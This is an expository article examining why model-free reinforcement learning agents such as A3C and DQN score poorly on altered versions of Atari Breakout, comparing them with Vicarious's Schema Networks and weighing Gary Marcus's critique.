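# Why Model-Free Atari Agents Fail on Altered Versions of Breakout

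## Breakout, model-free learning and the two explanations of the failure

Breakout is a ball-and-paddle video game that Atari released in arcades in 1976 and on its 2600 home console in 1978. In the 2010s AI researchers began using it, along with several dozen other Atari games, to test reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns what to do from reward. By 2016 the best such agents far outscored people at Breakout. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested one of these agents, A3C, on altered versions of the game, with the paddle a few pixels higher or a wall in the middle of the screen. A3C scored far below the system the team had built at their company, Vicarious. Researchers still disagree about why, and much of the disagreement is about what an agent of this kind receives as input, what it computes and what it never encounters in training.

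### The game and the agent's view of it

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle left and right near the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play. The ball rebounds off the paddle, the ceiling and the sides of the screen, and destroys any brick it hits in the wall at the top. On the Atari 2600, that wall has six rows, with bricks in the higher rows worth more points, and a player who clears two walls reaches the maximum score of 864. The player has five lives and loses one each time the ball gets past the paddle. The angle of the rebound depends on where the ball hits the paddle, so a good player can aim.

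Researchers run the game in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard software for training and testing agents on Atari 2600 games. The game's documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, lists four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right and move left. The software returns the screen as a grid of 210 by 160 colored pixels, and the reward is the points earned in the last step. DeepMind's agents receive the four most recent frames, converted to grayscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked into one input. They need several frames because one shows the ball's position but not its direction. The input doesn't label the ball, paddle or bricks, and the agent never receives the rules.

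The ALE offers twelve modes of Breakout and two difficulty settings. Its current default version also repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of taking the new one, so an agent can't reliably replay a memorized sequence of moves. But the default uses only one mode and one difficulty, so an agent that trains on it for hundreds of millions of frames always sees the paddle at the same height.

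### Policy, value and the A3C update

A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), in which the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The same network also estimates the *value* of the current state, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it keeps playing as it does now. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.99 per decision. Each decision lasts four frames, so a brick broken a hundred decisions from now, nearly seven seconds away, adds about 37% of its points to the current value.

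The agent plays up to five decisions at a time. For each of them, the algorithm then shifts the network's weights in the direction

$$\Big(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k-1}+\gamma^{k}V_w(s_{t+k})-V_w(s_t)\Big)\;\nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_{\theta}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at decision $t$ (for Breakout, the stacked frames), $a_t$ is the action the agent took, and $\pi_{\theta}(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of that action under the policy with weights $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly increases the quantity written after it. The reward that followed the action is $r_t$, the reward one decision later is $r_{t+1}$, and so on, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor of 0.99. $V_w$, or $V$ for short, is the value estimate with weights $w$, which in practice are shared with $\theta$ except in the output layers.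 The number of decisions from $t$ to the end of the stretch is $k$, which is at most five. If the game ends there, $V_w(s_{t+k})$ is zero.

The large bracket estimates the *advantage* of the action, or how much better the outcome was than the value estimate. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely. Another step moves $V$ toward the rewards received, and a small bonus for randomness (weight 0.01) keeps the policy from settling on one action too early.

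In Breakout, five decisions cover a third of a second, and the ball often takes longer than that to travel from paddle to brick. The credit for hitting the ball well therefore has to pass through $V$. States with the ball about to hit a brick gain value first, then the states that lead to them, and eventually those where the paddle is under a falling ball.

"Asynchronous" refers to the several copies of the agent, sixteen in the Atari experiments, that play at once and update one shared set of weights. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the copies encounter a variety of unrelated states, which makes the stream of training data steadier. But these states all come from the same version of Breakout. The method worked very well on that game. Mnih and colleagues reported that after four days of training on 16 processor cores, the agent scored an average of 681.9, or 766.8 for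 a version with a recurrent memory, compared with 303.9 for DeepMind's earlier agent, DQN.

In the formula, $V$ predicts a single number, the future score, and nothing predicts the next image. A3C is *model-free* because it learns a policy and values directly from reward, without learning to predict how the game will unfold. A *model-based* agent learns to make such predictions and uses them to choose actions. The Schema Network, Vicarious's rival system, is model-based. It learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, for instance that the paddle moves left when the player presses left and the space there is empty, and then searches for a chain of these rules that ends in a reward. If a wall appears in the middle of the screen, a planner of this kind can apply the old rules to the new layout. A3C has stored only the policy, and it needs new rewards to revise it.

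The result depends heavily on whether the test lets the agent learn from that fresh reward. *Zero-shot transfer* is performance on a changed task with no further training on it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines this strictly, allowing neither training in the test environment nor data from it. *Fine-tuning* means training the network further on the changed task, so the test measures how fast it recovers. An agent can do badly at zero-shot transfer and still do well with fine-tuning. Kirk and colleagues point out that ordinary Atari research scored each policy on exactly the environment it had trained on, so it tested neither. The comparison that made A3C's failure on Breakout famous was zero-shot.

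### How an agent got credit for the tunnel

The failure attracted attention partly because another model-free agent, DQN, was already famous for playing Breakout cleverly. DQN, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in February 2015, learns the expected future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) announced the paper in *From Pixels to Actions* and wrote that DQN had found "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" in certain games. Their example was Breakout, where DQN first dug a tunnel at one end of the brick wall so that the ball could bounce around behind the wall and knock out bricks from there.

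Popular accounts made slightly stronger claims. *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, in *Discover*, said that after 600 episodes the computer "finds and exploits the optimal strategy". The caption of a widely shared video said that after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that tunneling works best. The psychologist Gary Marcus quoted and rejected that caption in *Deep Learning* (2018), arguing that the system had "just learned specific contingencies for particular scenarios". As evidence, he cited failures on the versions with the raised paddle and the added wall.

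The footage shows the agent tunneling, so the dispute is over what produced this behavior. Once the ball is above the wall, it can destroy a long run of bricks without any help from the paddle. The agent therefore learns to assign a high value to images with an almost finished tunnel and to favor actions that tend to lead to them. To do this, its network must distinguish these images from others. It doesn't have to represent a tunnel as a means to an end, though it might. An agent could score highly on the original game with or without such a representation, so researchers turned to altered games, and some later tested tunneling directly on new brick layouts.

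### The two explanations

According to the *pixel-pattern explanation*, the agent fails because its policy ties actions to familiar image patterns rather than to objects and their effects. According to the *training-variation explanation*, it fails because it was never trained on the kind of variation it is tested on. Vicarious gives both explanations within a few lines of its 2017 blog post on the experiment, *General Game Playing With Schema Networks*. It argues that A3C's apparent intelligence amounts to "stimulus-response mappings that rely on brittle cues" and also describes the agent as overfitting to the statistics of the one version of the game it had trained on.

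The two explanations are compatible. The pixel-pattern explanation is about what the trained policy computes, and the training-variation explanation is about why training produced such a policy. For example, one Breakout policy might move the paddle to the point where the ball will cross the paddle's current height. Another might move it to the point where the ball will cross a fixed row of pixels, the row the paddle has always occupied. In the training game, both policies choose the same action in every state and earn the same score, so the update rule gives no advantage to the first.

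The fixed row is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in training but doesn't make that action right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes a real case from Pong, Atari's table-tennis game. The computer opponent moves by a fixed rule based on the ball's position, so an agent can use the opponent as a cue. If A3C learned the fixed-row policy, the pixel-pattern explanation correctly describes that policy and the training-variation explanation accounts for how it arose.

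People disagree mainly about what the same network and algorithm would have learned from a game in which the paddle's height kept changing. Some think that relying on a fixed row would no longer earn reward, so the policy would come to depend on the relation between ball and paddle. Others think the network would store more patterns, one set for each height.

In the A3C paper, Mnih and colleagues also trained the agent in Labyrinth, a 3D environment that generates a new random maze for every episode. The agent earned 1 point for each apple and 10 for each portal it reached, and it averaged around 50 points per minute-long episode in mazes it had not seen before. So a model-free agent can cope with unfamiliar layouts when it has trained on many different ones. This is weaker support for the training-variation explanation than it may seem, because the new mazes came from the same generator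 as the old ones, whereas a wall in the middle of Breakout resembles nothing in the training game.

### Three kinds of change

Changes to Breakout differ in what they require of an agent. Some alter only the game's appearance. A new background color or pattern, for example, doesn't affect how the ball moves or which action is right in any situation, so a policy that depended only on the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks would perform just as well.

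Raising the paddle leaves the same strategy workable but changes its timing. If the paddle is raised by $d$ pixels, and the ball falls $v_y$ pixels per frame and drifts sideways by $v_x$, the ball reaches the paddle's height $d/v_y$ frames sooner and $d\,v_x/v_y$ pixels short of the old meeting point. For a raise of four pixels and a ball falling at 45 degrees, that is four pixels short. A sixteen-pixel paddle centered on the old meeting point would still return the ball if it got there in time, but a paddle that usually catches the ball with its edge, or at the last moment, could miss. The change in geometry alone therefore doesn't guarantee failure when the raise is small. But the raise also changes the image, because paddle pixels now appear in rows where they never appeared during training, and we can't tell from a low score which of the two changes caused it.

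A wall in the middle of the screen can require a new strategy, because the player now has to aim around it. Kansky and colleagues said they chose variants with similar dynamics but different layouts, "requiring different policies to achieve high scores", and wrote that A3C's failure "comes as no surprise". An agent that identified every object perfectly but had stored only a policy for the old layout might also fail, so a zero-shot test with a new wall is largely a test of planning.

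The table shows what to expect under each explanation. "Entity input" means the agent is told which object each pixel belongs to instead of having to learn it.

| Test | Pixel-pattern explanation | Training-variation explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New background, same rules | Failure, because the familiar patterns have gone | Failure, if the background never varied in training |
| Raised paddle | Failure | Failure, until paddle height varies in training |
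| New wall | Failure | Failure, until training includes walls to aim around |
| Entity input added | Large gain if the trouble is finding objects in pixels; small gain if it is learning their effects | Small gain, because the objects' layout still never varies |
| Training on varied layouts | Gain mainly on layouts close to those in training | Gain that extends to new layouts of the same kind |

For an agent with ordinary training, the first three rows list the same prediction in both columns, so failures on raised paddles and new walls can't decide between the explanations, however many or severe they are. A success would be more informative. If an agent trained with a constant background kept its score on an unfamiliar one, both explanations would need qualifying, because the policy would have learned to ignore the background even though nothing in training taught it to.

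Entity input only partly separates the explanations. A large gain would suggest that the agent failed because it had trouble finding the objects, and would count against the training-variation explanation. A small gain would fit the training-variation explanation, but it would fit equally well with the claim that A3C never learns how objects affect one another, even when they are labeled for it.

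Training on varied layouts is the most informative of the five tests, but the result depends heavily on how far the test layouts are from the training ones. If an agent trained with the paddle at ten heights also plays well at an eleventh in between, it may have learned the relation between ball and paddle, or it may be blending patterns from neighboring heights. Testing it at a height well outside the training range would better distinguish these possibilities.

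## The 2017 comparison between Schema Networks and A3C

Kansky and colleagues presented their experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning in August 2017. The experiment used Vicarious's own version of Breakout instead of Atari's. This made it easy to move the paddle or add a wall and leave everything else unchanged. In Vicarious's version, the agent gains points when the ball hits a brick and loses points when the ball gets past the paddle, so scores can fall below zero. In the Atari game, the player loses a life for a dropped ball but no points. Episodes in the main tests lasted at most 2,500 frames, and good play scored around 40 points, so these scores aren't comparable with the hundreds of points that A3C scores on the Atari game.

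### The variants

The team reported results on five altered versions:

- **Offset Paddle.** The paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- **Middle Wall.** The ball rebounds from a wall in the middle of the screen.
- **Random Target.** A block of bricks disappears when the ball hits any of them, then reappears somewhere else at random.
- **Juggling.** There are three balls and no bricks. The best possible score is zero, for never dropping a ball.
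- **Half Negative Bricks.** Bricks on one half of the wall add a point and bricks on the other half subtract one.

The released game code includes a sixth version, with moving obstacles, for which the paper gives no score. Kansky and colleagues wrote in the draft they submitted for review that this version "required additional training to adapt to the new dynamics". The zero-shot results therefore cover changes in layout but not in how objects move.

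### Training and inputs

A3C trained on 200,000 frames of Standard Breakout, the unaltered game. The Schema Network trained on 100,000 frames of a reduced version called Mini Breakout, so even Standard Breakout was a transfer test for it. The researchers trained each model five times, then tested the trained models on the variants with no further training.

At the Atari's 60 frames per second, 200,000 frames would be about 56 minutes of play. Atari agents commonly train for hundreds of millions of frames, roughly a thousand times as many. Vicarious's game may well be easier to learn, but 200,000 frames is still little training for a method that learns only from reward.

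The two systems also received different inputs. A Schema Network works from a list of objects, which Kansky and colleagues assumed a separate vision system would supply. In the experiment, every pixel of every object counted as an entity, with a label for the part it formed: one of 21 parts of a brick, one of 30 parts of the paddle, the wall or the ball. To make the comparison fairer, the team trained one version of A3C on the ordinary color image and another with 34 extra image channels containing entity information. Four marked the shape each pixel belonged to, and the other 30 marked the individual pixels of the paddle. The team left out similar channels for the parts of bricks to save training time, and argued that removing irrelevant detail could only help A3C.

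The extra channels gave A3C much the same information about each frame as the Schema Network had. But a Schema Network's rules are templates that refer to neighboring positions and apply anywhere on the screen, so what it learns about a ball meeting the paddle in one row holds in every row. A3C has to learn from experience that the same rule holds in other rows, and the paddle stayed in one row throughout its training.

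### The scores

The table gives the average score per episode on the zero-shot tests. Each A3C figure averages the two best of five training runs, and each Schema Network figure averages all five.

| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Breakout | not given | not given | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset Paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
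| Middle Wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random Target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The Schema Network scored higher than A3C throughout, and on Juggling it hardly dropped a ball. Kansky and colleagues wrote that its averages beat the best A3C scores by more than one standard deviation in every case. On Juggling, the gap with the entity-input version of A3C is only just that large, at 17.41 points against an A3C standard deviation of 17.39.

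The Schema Network scored slightly higher with the raised paddle than on the standard game. The difference is within the spread, but it could be real, because the ball has less distance to cover when the paddle is closer to the bricks and can hit more of them in 2,500 frames. Offset Paddle is therefore probably no harder, for an agent that can handle the shift, than the game A3C trained on.

### What a raised paddle does to a policy

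The expected damage from the raise depends on its size, but the published descriptions are vague. The paper gives it as "a few pixels", and Vicarious' *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, the guide to the released game code, uses the phrase "slightly raised".

An illustrative calculation shows why the size matters, and why the policy matters more. With the paddle raised by $k$ pixels, the ball arrives $k/v_y$ frames early and $k v_x/v_y$ pixels short of the old meeting point, as before. But the paddle may still be on its way there too. Suppose a policy moves the paddle sideways by $v_p$ pixels per frame (all speeds are constant, with rightward motion positive), so that its center would reach the old meeting point exactly when the ball did. When the ball arrives early, the paddle still has $k v_p/v_y$ pixels to go, and the distance between its center and the ball is

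$$g=\frac{k\,\lvert v_x-v_p\rvert}{v_y}$$

The paddle in Vicarious's game has 30 pixels. If the pixels form two rows of 15, the paddle catches a ball up to about 7 pixels from its center. For a ball falling at 45 degrees, with $v_x=v_y=1$, the table lists $g$ in pixels for three policies that all return this ball in the training game.

| Policy | $v_p$ | Raise of 2 | Raise of 4 | Raise of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
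| Waits at the old meeting point | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 (miss) |
| Rushes in at the last moment, against the ball's drift | −2 | 6 | 12 (miss) | 24 (miss) |
| Stays under the ball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy that keeps the paddle under the ball never misses, as long as the paddle can move sideways as fast as the ball does. It doesn't depend on where the ball will land, because the paddle is already lined up with the ball when the ball reaches the new row.

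This policy is also about as simple as a reaction can be. The agent moves left if the ball is to the left and right if it is to the right. It doesn't need to predict anything or know what the paddle does to the ball. Kansky and colleagues took A3C's low scores on Offset Paddle as a sign that it "has not learned the causal nature of controlling the paddle with actions". That may be true, but an agent without that knowledge could have passed the test. The failure shows that A3C didn't learn to stay under the ball in a form that works at a new paddle height, but not that a purely reactive policy has to fail.

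If the real shift was about four pixels and A3C usually waited at the meeting point, an average score as low as 0.60 suggests a problem beyond the geometry, such as a network that responds badly to paddle pixels in unfamiliar rows. A3C might equally have learned to arrive at the last moment, so that a shift of a few pixels would make it miss often. The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but a record of the paddle's position at each miss would help.

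### The wall and the Progressive Network

To score on Middle Wall, the agent has to choose which part of the paddle meets the ball to send it around the wall. A ball that hits the underside of the wall comes back down without touching a brick, so an agent that returns it the same way each time could keep it in play indefinitely and score nothing. Random Target also rewards deliberate aim. Kansky and colleagues wrote that the policy A3C learned for the standard game "is no longer applicable" in the variants. That description fits Middle Wall much better than the raised paddle, where a policy that was good enough on the standard game could carry over unchanged.

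With image input alone, A3C averaged higher with the wall (9.55) than with the raised paddle (0.60), although we might have expected the opposite. This may be because the wall leaves the bottom of the screen as it was in training, so the agent can still return the ball, while a raised paddle changes the image at every attempted save. With entity input, however, A3C averaged lower with the wall (8.00) than with the raised paddle (11.10), and the spreads are too wide for us to be confident in either ordering.

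The team also tested whether a model-free agent could learn to deal with the wall with some practice. They used a Progressive Network, an extension of A3C designed for transfer. One A3C network is trained on the first game, and its weights are then frozen. A second network trains on the new game and can use the features the first has learned. Kansky and colleagues gave both the Progressive Network and the Schema Network 100,000 frames of pretraining and then 45,000 frames of Middle Wall. (The paper's text gives the pretraining game as Large Breakout, but the caption of its graph gives it as Standard Breakout.) The Schema Network played well from the start and learned nothing further, since it already had all the rules it needed. The Progressive Network took "significant time to learn".

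This test measures learning speed, so it avoids the main weakness of the zero-shot test with the wall, where A3C had no chance to learn that it needed to aim. It shows that the Schema Network adapts far more quickly. But it doesn't include an A3C agent trained on Middle Wall from scratch, so we can't tell whether the Progressive Network's earlier training helped a little, made no difference or slowed its learning.

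### Missing baselines

To say that an agent failed to transfer, we need to know how well it played before the change. The score table has no entry for A3C on Standard Breakout. Kansky and colleagues correctly explain that A3C has no zero-shot score there because it trained on that game, but its ordinary score would provide the baseline. Vicarious says in its blog post that the agent "achieved expert scores on the original game" but gives no figure. The paper does plot A3C's progress on Mini Breakout, using the best of five runs because A3C "did not converge as reliably" as the Schema Network, but the agents in the zero-shot table trained on the standard version.

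The table also has no scores for an agent that acts at random. In a game with penalties, zero isn't the bottom of the scale, so an average of 0.60 might reflect a fair amount of skill. A common way to allow for this is to measure how much of its advantage over random play an agent keeps:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{S_{\text{variant}}-R_{\text{variant}}}{S_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $S$ is the agent's average score and $R$ is the average score of random play. Depending on $R$, A3C's average of 0.60 on Offset Paddle in the table could reflect a near-total collapse or a much milder decline. Suppose, for illustration, that A3C scored 30 on the standard game. If random play scored −2 on both versions, A3C would have kept 8% of its advantage over random play. If random play scored −20 on both, A3C would have kept 41%.

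None of this casts doubt on the gap between the two systems. The comparison understates the gap because it uses A3C's two best runs out of five, while the Schema Network's average includes its worst runs. It remains unclear how much of A3C's low score came from moving the paddle and how much was there before. Short training is unlikely to fully explain such failures, since in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), an A3C agent that scored over 400 on Breakout got at most 3 points on altered versions.

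Vicarious's game was also deterministic, meaning that the same moves always led to the same result. Vicarious chose this because its own learning algorithm can't handle training data where identical situations have different outcomes. It added that Schema Networks don't memorize, so they don't need the ALE's safeguard against memorized moves. That defends the Schema Network's scores, but A3C may still have seen only a narrow range of ball paths in training. A3C chooses its actions by probability, which adds some variety, but randomly repeated actions or random starting positions would have added more. Some of its failure could come from this narrow training rather than from model-free learning in general.

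### Whether entity input helped

Vicarious called the benefit of entity input "only a minor improvement" in its blog post, but the paper suggests that this kind of input can improve both training efficiency and generalization in agents like A3C.

Entity input raised A3C's average score by 10.50 points on Offset Paddle, which raises the paddle, and by 21.83 on Juggling, which has three balls. These gains closed about 26% and 56% of the gap to the Schema Network. On Random Target the score rose by only 0.05 points, and on Middle Wall it fell by 1.55. The large gains came on the two variants where the agent mainly has to get the paddle under a ball, not on the two where it has to aim. If this pattern is real, part of A3C's difficulty was locating the paddle and balls in an unfamiliar image, but knowing their positions didn't give it a new strategy.

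However, the data are too limited to establish the pattern. Kansky and colleagues don't state whether the figures after the ± signs describe variation between test episodes or between training runs. If they describe variation between episodes, the gain on Offset Paddle would exceed twice its standard error with about 26 episodes per agent, and the loss on Middle Wall would do so with about 860. But running more episodes would only show more precisely how well particular networks play, and each A3C average comes from just two networks. Another pair, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, might have scored quite differently.

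If the figures instead describe the two runs, the table shows the uncertainty directly. A spread of 20.05 around an average of 0.60 would mean that one image-only network averaged about −14 with the raised paddle and the other about 15, which would be higher than the average for the version with entity input.

The table may also contain an error. The spread 17.44 appears both for A3C with entities on Offset Paddle and for A3C with the image only on Middle Wall. The spread 5.02 appears for both A3C with the image only and the Schema Network on Random Target. The draft that Kansky and colleagues submitted for review contains the same repetitions, so they weren't introduced during final editing. Two exact matches among thirteen numbers with two decimal places could be chance, but a copying error seems more likely. Such an error wouldn't affect the averages, but it would make the spread on Offset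 Paddle unreliable, and we need that spread to judge the effect of entity input.

### The test with varied training layouts

Half Negative Bricks is the only Breakout test in which the training game varied. Both systems trained on walls with eight colors of brick, six worth +1 and two worth −1. The negative bricks appeared in random positions a third of the time. In the test, the positive bricks filled one half of the wall and the negative bricks filled the other. An agent that had learned what each color was worth should have aimed for the positive half.

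The results changed considerably between the draft and the final paper.

| | Draft | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, image only | 5.95 ± 5.53 | −3.80 ± 7.55 |
| A3C, image and entities | −1.75 ± 6.93 | 1.55 ± 6.41 |
| Schema Network | 6.34 ± 4.53 | 5.77 ± 4.30 |

An agent that hit both halves equally often would gain and lose the same number of points from bricks, and finish at zero or a little below after penalties for dropped balls. The final A3C scores are consistent with that, and Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C showed no preference for either half. In the draft, though, A3C with the image only averaged 5.95, within 0.4 points of the Schema Network. The draft contains the same sentence about A3C showing no preference and scoring near zero, which doesn't fit that average.

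Both versions state the same training for A3C, 200,000 frames of the random layouts, and the team reported that it had converged. The Schema Network's training went from 100,000 frames of a mini version of the game to 200,000 frames of the full one, but its score barely changed. The final paper gives no reason for the drop of almost ten points in A3C's image-only score. The cause could be new training runs, a change in the game or a corrected mistake. Whatever it was, A3C's averages in this experiment can evidently shift by as much as the largest difference between systems in the final table. Even in that table, the Schema Network leads A3C with entities by only 4.22 points, less than either system's standard deviation.

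This makes the test poor evidence against the training-variation explanation, and the choice of training layouts weakens it further. When negative bricks are scattered at random, the left and right halves of the wall usually yield about the same reward, so A3C gained little in training from aiming at one half. A better test would have trained the agent on walls with the negative bricks clustered in different places, such as the top rows or one corner, and then tested it on a left-right split it had never seen.

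### Space Invaders and the missing baselines

For one other game, Vicarious did publish the baselines that are missing for Breakout. In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at aliens above and shelters from their fire behind bunkers. Vicarious again wrote its own version, with a maximum score of 50. It trained both systems on the original and tested them with only one alien, with two aliens, and with the bunkers 3% higher. Vicarious reported these averages, with spreads in brackets:

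| Version | A3C | Schema Network | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 44.2 (11.60) | 46.5 (5.98) | −8.65 (12.21) |
| Single Alien | 6.94 (6.52) | 9.7 (4.21) | 7.45 (6.49) |
| Double Alien | 6.06 (9.68) | 10.7 (3.35) | 0.58 (13.17) |
| Bunkers 3% Higher | 34.5 (17.64) | 45.4 (8.78) | −9.19 (12.77) |

On the original game the two systems were nearly equal, so here we can see what the change did to each. With the higher bunkers, A3C's advantage over random play went from 52.85 points to 43.69, which means it kept about 83%. The Schema Network kept 99%. (Elsewhere in the post, Vicarious gives −9.8 for random play on the original game, which would bring A3C's share down to 81%.)

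A3C's 9.7-point drop in score is probably real. If each figure averages 30 games, as Vicarious states for the Schema Network on the original version, the drop is about two and a half times its standard error. The spread of scores also grew by half, so A3C seems to have played some games normally and others badly. But the drop is far too small to call a collapse, and it doesn't match the post's general conclusion that small changes leave such agents "confused and unable to recover".

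The results were different with fewer aliens. With one alien, A3C did no better than random play. With two, its advantage over random play was a little over half the Schema Network's. A lack of similar experience is a harder explanation to support here, because an agent that averages 44 points out of 50 has presumably shot most of the aliens in many of its games, and so has often faced a nearly empty screen. Those late stages would still have differed from the test in other ways, such as the position of the last alien.

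Two features of Space Invaders could explain why moving the bunkers hurt A3C so much less than moving the paddle seems to have. The aliens act partly at random, so every training game was different, which should make the policy sturdier if the training-variation explanation is right. Raising the bunkers also leaves the ship where it was, so the agent can still aim and shoot as before, whereas the paddle is involved in every point an agent scores in Breakout. Raising the ship instead of the bunkers could separate the two explanations, but Vicarious didn't report that experiment.

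### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Vicarious released its Breakout variants as Python code, so other researchers can play them and train agents on them. The guide to the code covers only the games, and anyone repeating the comparison would have to supply both an A3C agent and a Schema Network. No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment. *Toybox* (2019) reports a related test that used unfamiliar ball angles in another rewritten Breakout, also called Toybox.

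The closest thing to a replication concerns the Schema Network's half of the comparison. Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020), in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, built a modified version of the system whose rules predict changes from one frame to the next. They tested it on a deterministic Breakout that gave one point for each of 36 bricks and deducted one for each dropped ball. Like the original, their system received the type of object each pixel belonged to. It learned to play well but left bricks standing in some episodes. Once the ball had opened a way through to the top of the screen, the next reward could be too far ahead for the planner to find.

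Gorodetskiy and colleagues then added a second ball and ran the system with no further training. Its average score stayed about the same over five runs. This result, from a team outside Vicarious, supports the claim that a planner with learned rules about objects can handle some new situations immediately. The team didn't try a raised paddle or a wall.

The comparison agent, DQN, needed far more steps to reach the same score on the standard game. It was trained only once and never given the second ball, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model-free agent would have failed with two balls.

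## What critics of deep reinforcement learning made of the result

Vicarious interpreted the result under the heading "Deep RL wins the game but misses the point". It argued that an intelligent agent that can play standard Breakout should adapt easily to a higher paddle or an extra wall, as would any agent that understands cause and effect. Because A3C had trouble with these changes, Vicarious concluded that such agents merely map stimuli to responses.

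The blog post compares A3C with a person seeing Breakout for the first time, who picks out a ball, a paddle and bricks within seconds. Vicarious attributes this to the person's prior experience of the world. Because the person has had years of varied training and A3C had only 200,000 frames of a single game, the comparison fits the training-variation explanation at least as well as the pixel-pattern one.

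Vicarious had better evidence about what its own system had learned than about what A3C had failed to learn. Anyone can read a Schema Network's rules and check whether any describes a ball bouncing off a brick. For A3C, the post provides footage and scores but no analysis of the network's internal features. Vicarious also relied on footage to praise its own system, writing that clips of the Schema Network playing altered versions of Space Invaders illustrate the agent's "intentionality", since the player seems to dodge bullets and shelter under a bunker. People had drawn the same kind of inference from the video of DQN tunneling.

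A talk abstract from Vicarious, on the website of RCTN, a theoretical neuroscience center at Berkeley, makes a milder criticism. It acknowledges A3C's good results but calls its behavior "somewhat underwhelming" compared with what we expect of people in generalization, resistance to noise and speed of learning. The scores support this claim about performance without any theory of what the network understands.

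### Marcus's argument

The claim about concepts reached a wider audience through Marcus, who posted *Deep Learning* on January 2, 2018. The paper lists ten problems with deep learning, and the Breakout result is his main example of the second, that deep learning is shallow and transfers poorly to new situations. His argument has three steps:

1. A3C fails when researchers make minor changes to Breakout, such as raising the paddle or inserting a wall.
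2. An agent that had the concept of a paddle or a wall would not fail on such changes.
3. A3C therefore lacks these concepts, and crediting it with them is an "overattribution", a term from comparative psychology for reading more understanding into an animal's behavior than is there.

Marcus doesn't spell out the middle step, but his conclusion needs it.

The claim that A3C fails on altered versions of Breakout is broadly right, although Vicarious never published its score on the unaltered version, which would show how far its performance fell. It is less clear that the failure extends to DQN, the agent Marcus was criticizing. The tunneling video shows DQN playing the Atari game, whereas Vicarious tested A3C on its own version of Breakout. Marcus fairly calls A3C a more efficient successor to DQN, but nobody had tested DQN with the raised paddle or the extra wall.

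To extend the point to DQN, Marcus cites a 2017 experiment in which researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI fooled both kinds of agent with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network go wrong. These examples show that harmful changes exist, but not that an ordinary change, made without the aim of fooling the network, will do harm. Marcus also mentions similar failures that his own startup, Geometric Intelligence, found in a slalom game, but he gives no scores.

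The argument also uses "wall" in two senses. In the video's caption it means the bricks that the ball destroys, but the wall that Vicarious inserted is a barrier that the ball bounces off. An agent could know a lot about breaking through bricks without having learned anything about sending a ball around a barrier. So the Middle Wall test is weak evidence of whether DQN understood what it was doing when it tunneled.

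### Does failure show that a concept is missing?

Having a concept doesn't guarantee success at a task that involves it. A beginner at billiards knows what a cushion is but still misses most shots that have to bounce off one. Similarly, a model-free agent might represent the wall in Middle Wall accurately and still lack a policy for getting around it.

The raised paddle is a better test, because the old strategy still works. Someone who knew what the paddle was for would probably cope. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes:

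$$\frac{P(\text{lacks concept}\mid\text{fails})}{P(\text{has concept}\mid\text{fails})}=\frac{P(\text{fails}\mid\text{lacks concept})}{P(\text{fails}\mid\text{has concept})}\times\frac{P(\text{lacks concept})}{P(\text{has concept})}$$

Failure with the wall is weaker evidence that an agent lacks the relevant concept than failure with the raised paddle, even though it looks more dramatic. Nearly every model-free agent trained on the ordinary game might fail with the wall, whether or not it has the concept. Suppose the agent is initially as likely to have the concept as to lack it. If 90% of agents without the concept and 20% of agents with it would fail with the raised paddle, a failure raises the probability that the concept is missing from 50% to 82%. If the corresponding figures for the wall are 95% and 80%, a failure raises the probability only to 54%. These percentages are invented, but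 any plausible ones would make the wall the weaker evidence.

Marcus's argument also depends on what counts as a concept. He writes that the system hadn't learned a concept of wall "that was robust". If a robust concept is defined as one that survives changes like these, the middle step of his argument is automatically true, but his conclusion only restates the scores. If a concept is instead something inside the network that helps explain its behavior, the conclusion is more interesting, but the scores alone can't establish it.

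Marcus's claim that it is "misleading to credit" such agents with these concepts is better supported than his stronger claim that the system "has learned no such thing". A video of tunneling isn't enough evidence that a program realizes anything, and it is up to those who say it does to support that claim. At the time, researchers couldn't use the standard Atari software, the ALE, to properly test whether the system had learned these concepts. *Toybox* pointed out in 2019 that the ALE offered no way to test whether agents trained on Breakout learn to build tunnels.

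### What Marcus's account says about training

Marcus's description of neural networks makes the paddle failure a little puzzling. He says most deep learning systems use convolution, which applies the same feature detectors across the whole image. A network can therefore recognize a circle in the bottom right as the same shape as one in the top left, even if none of its training images had a circle in the bottom right. By that logic, it should detect a paddle a few pixels higher about as well as one in the usual position.

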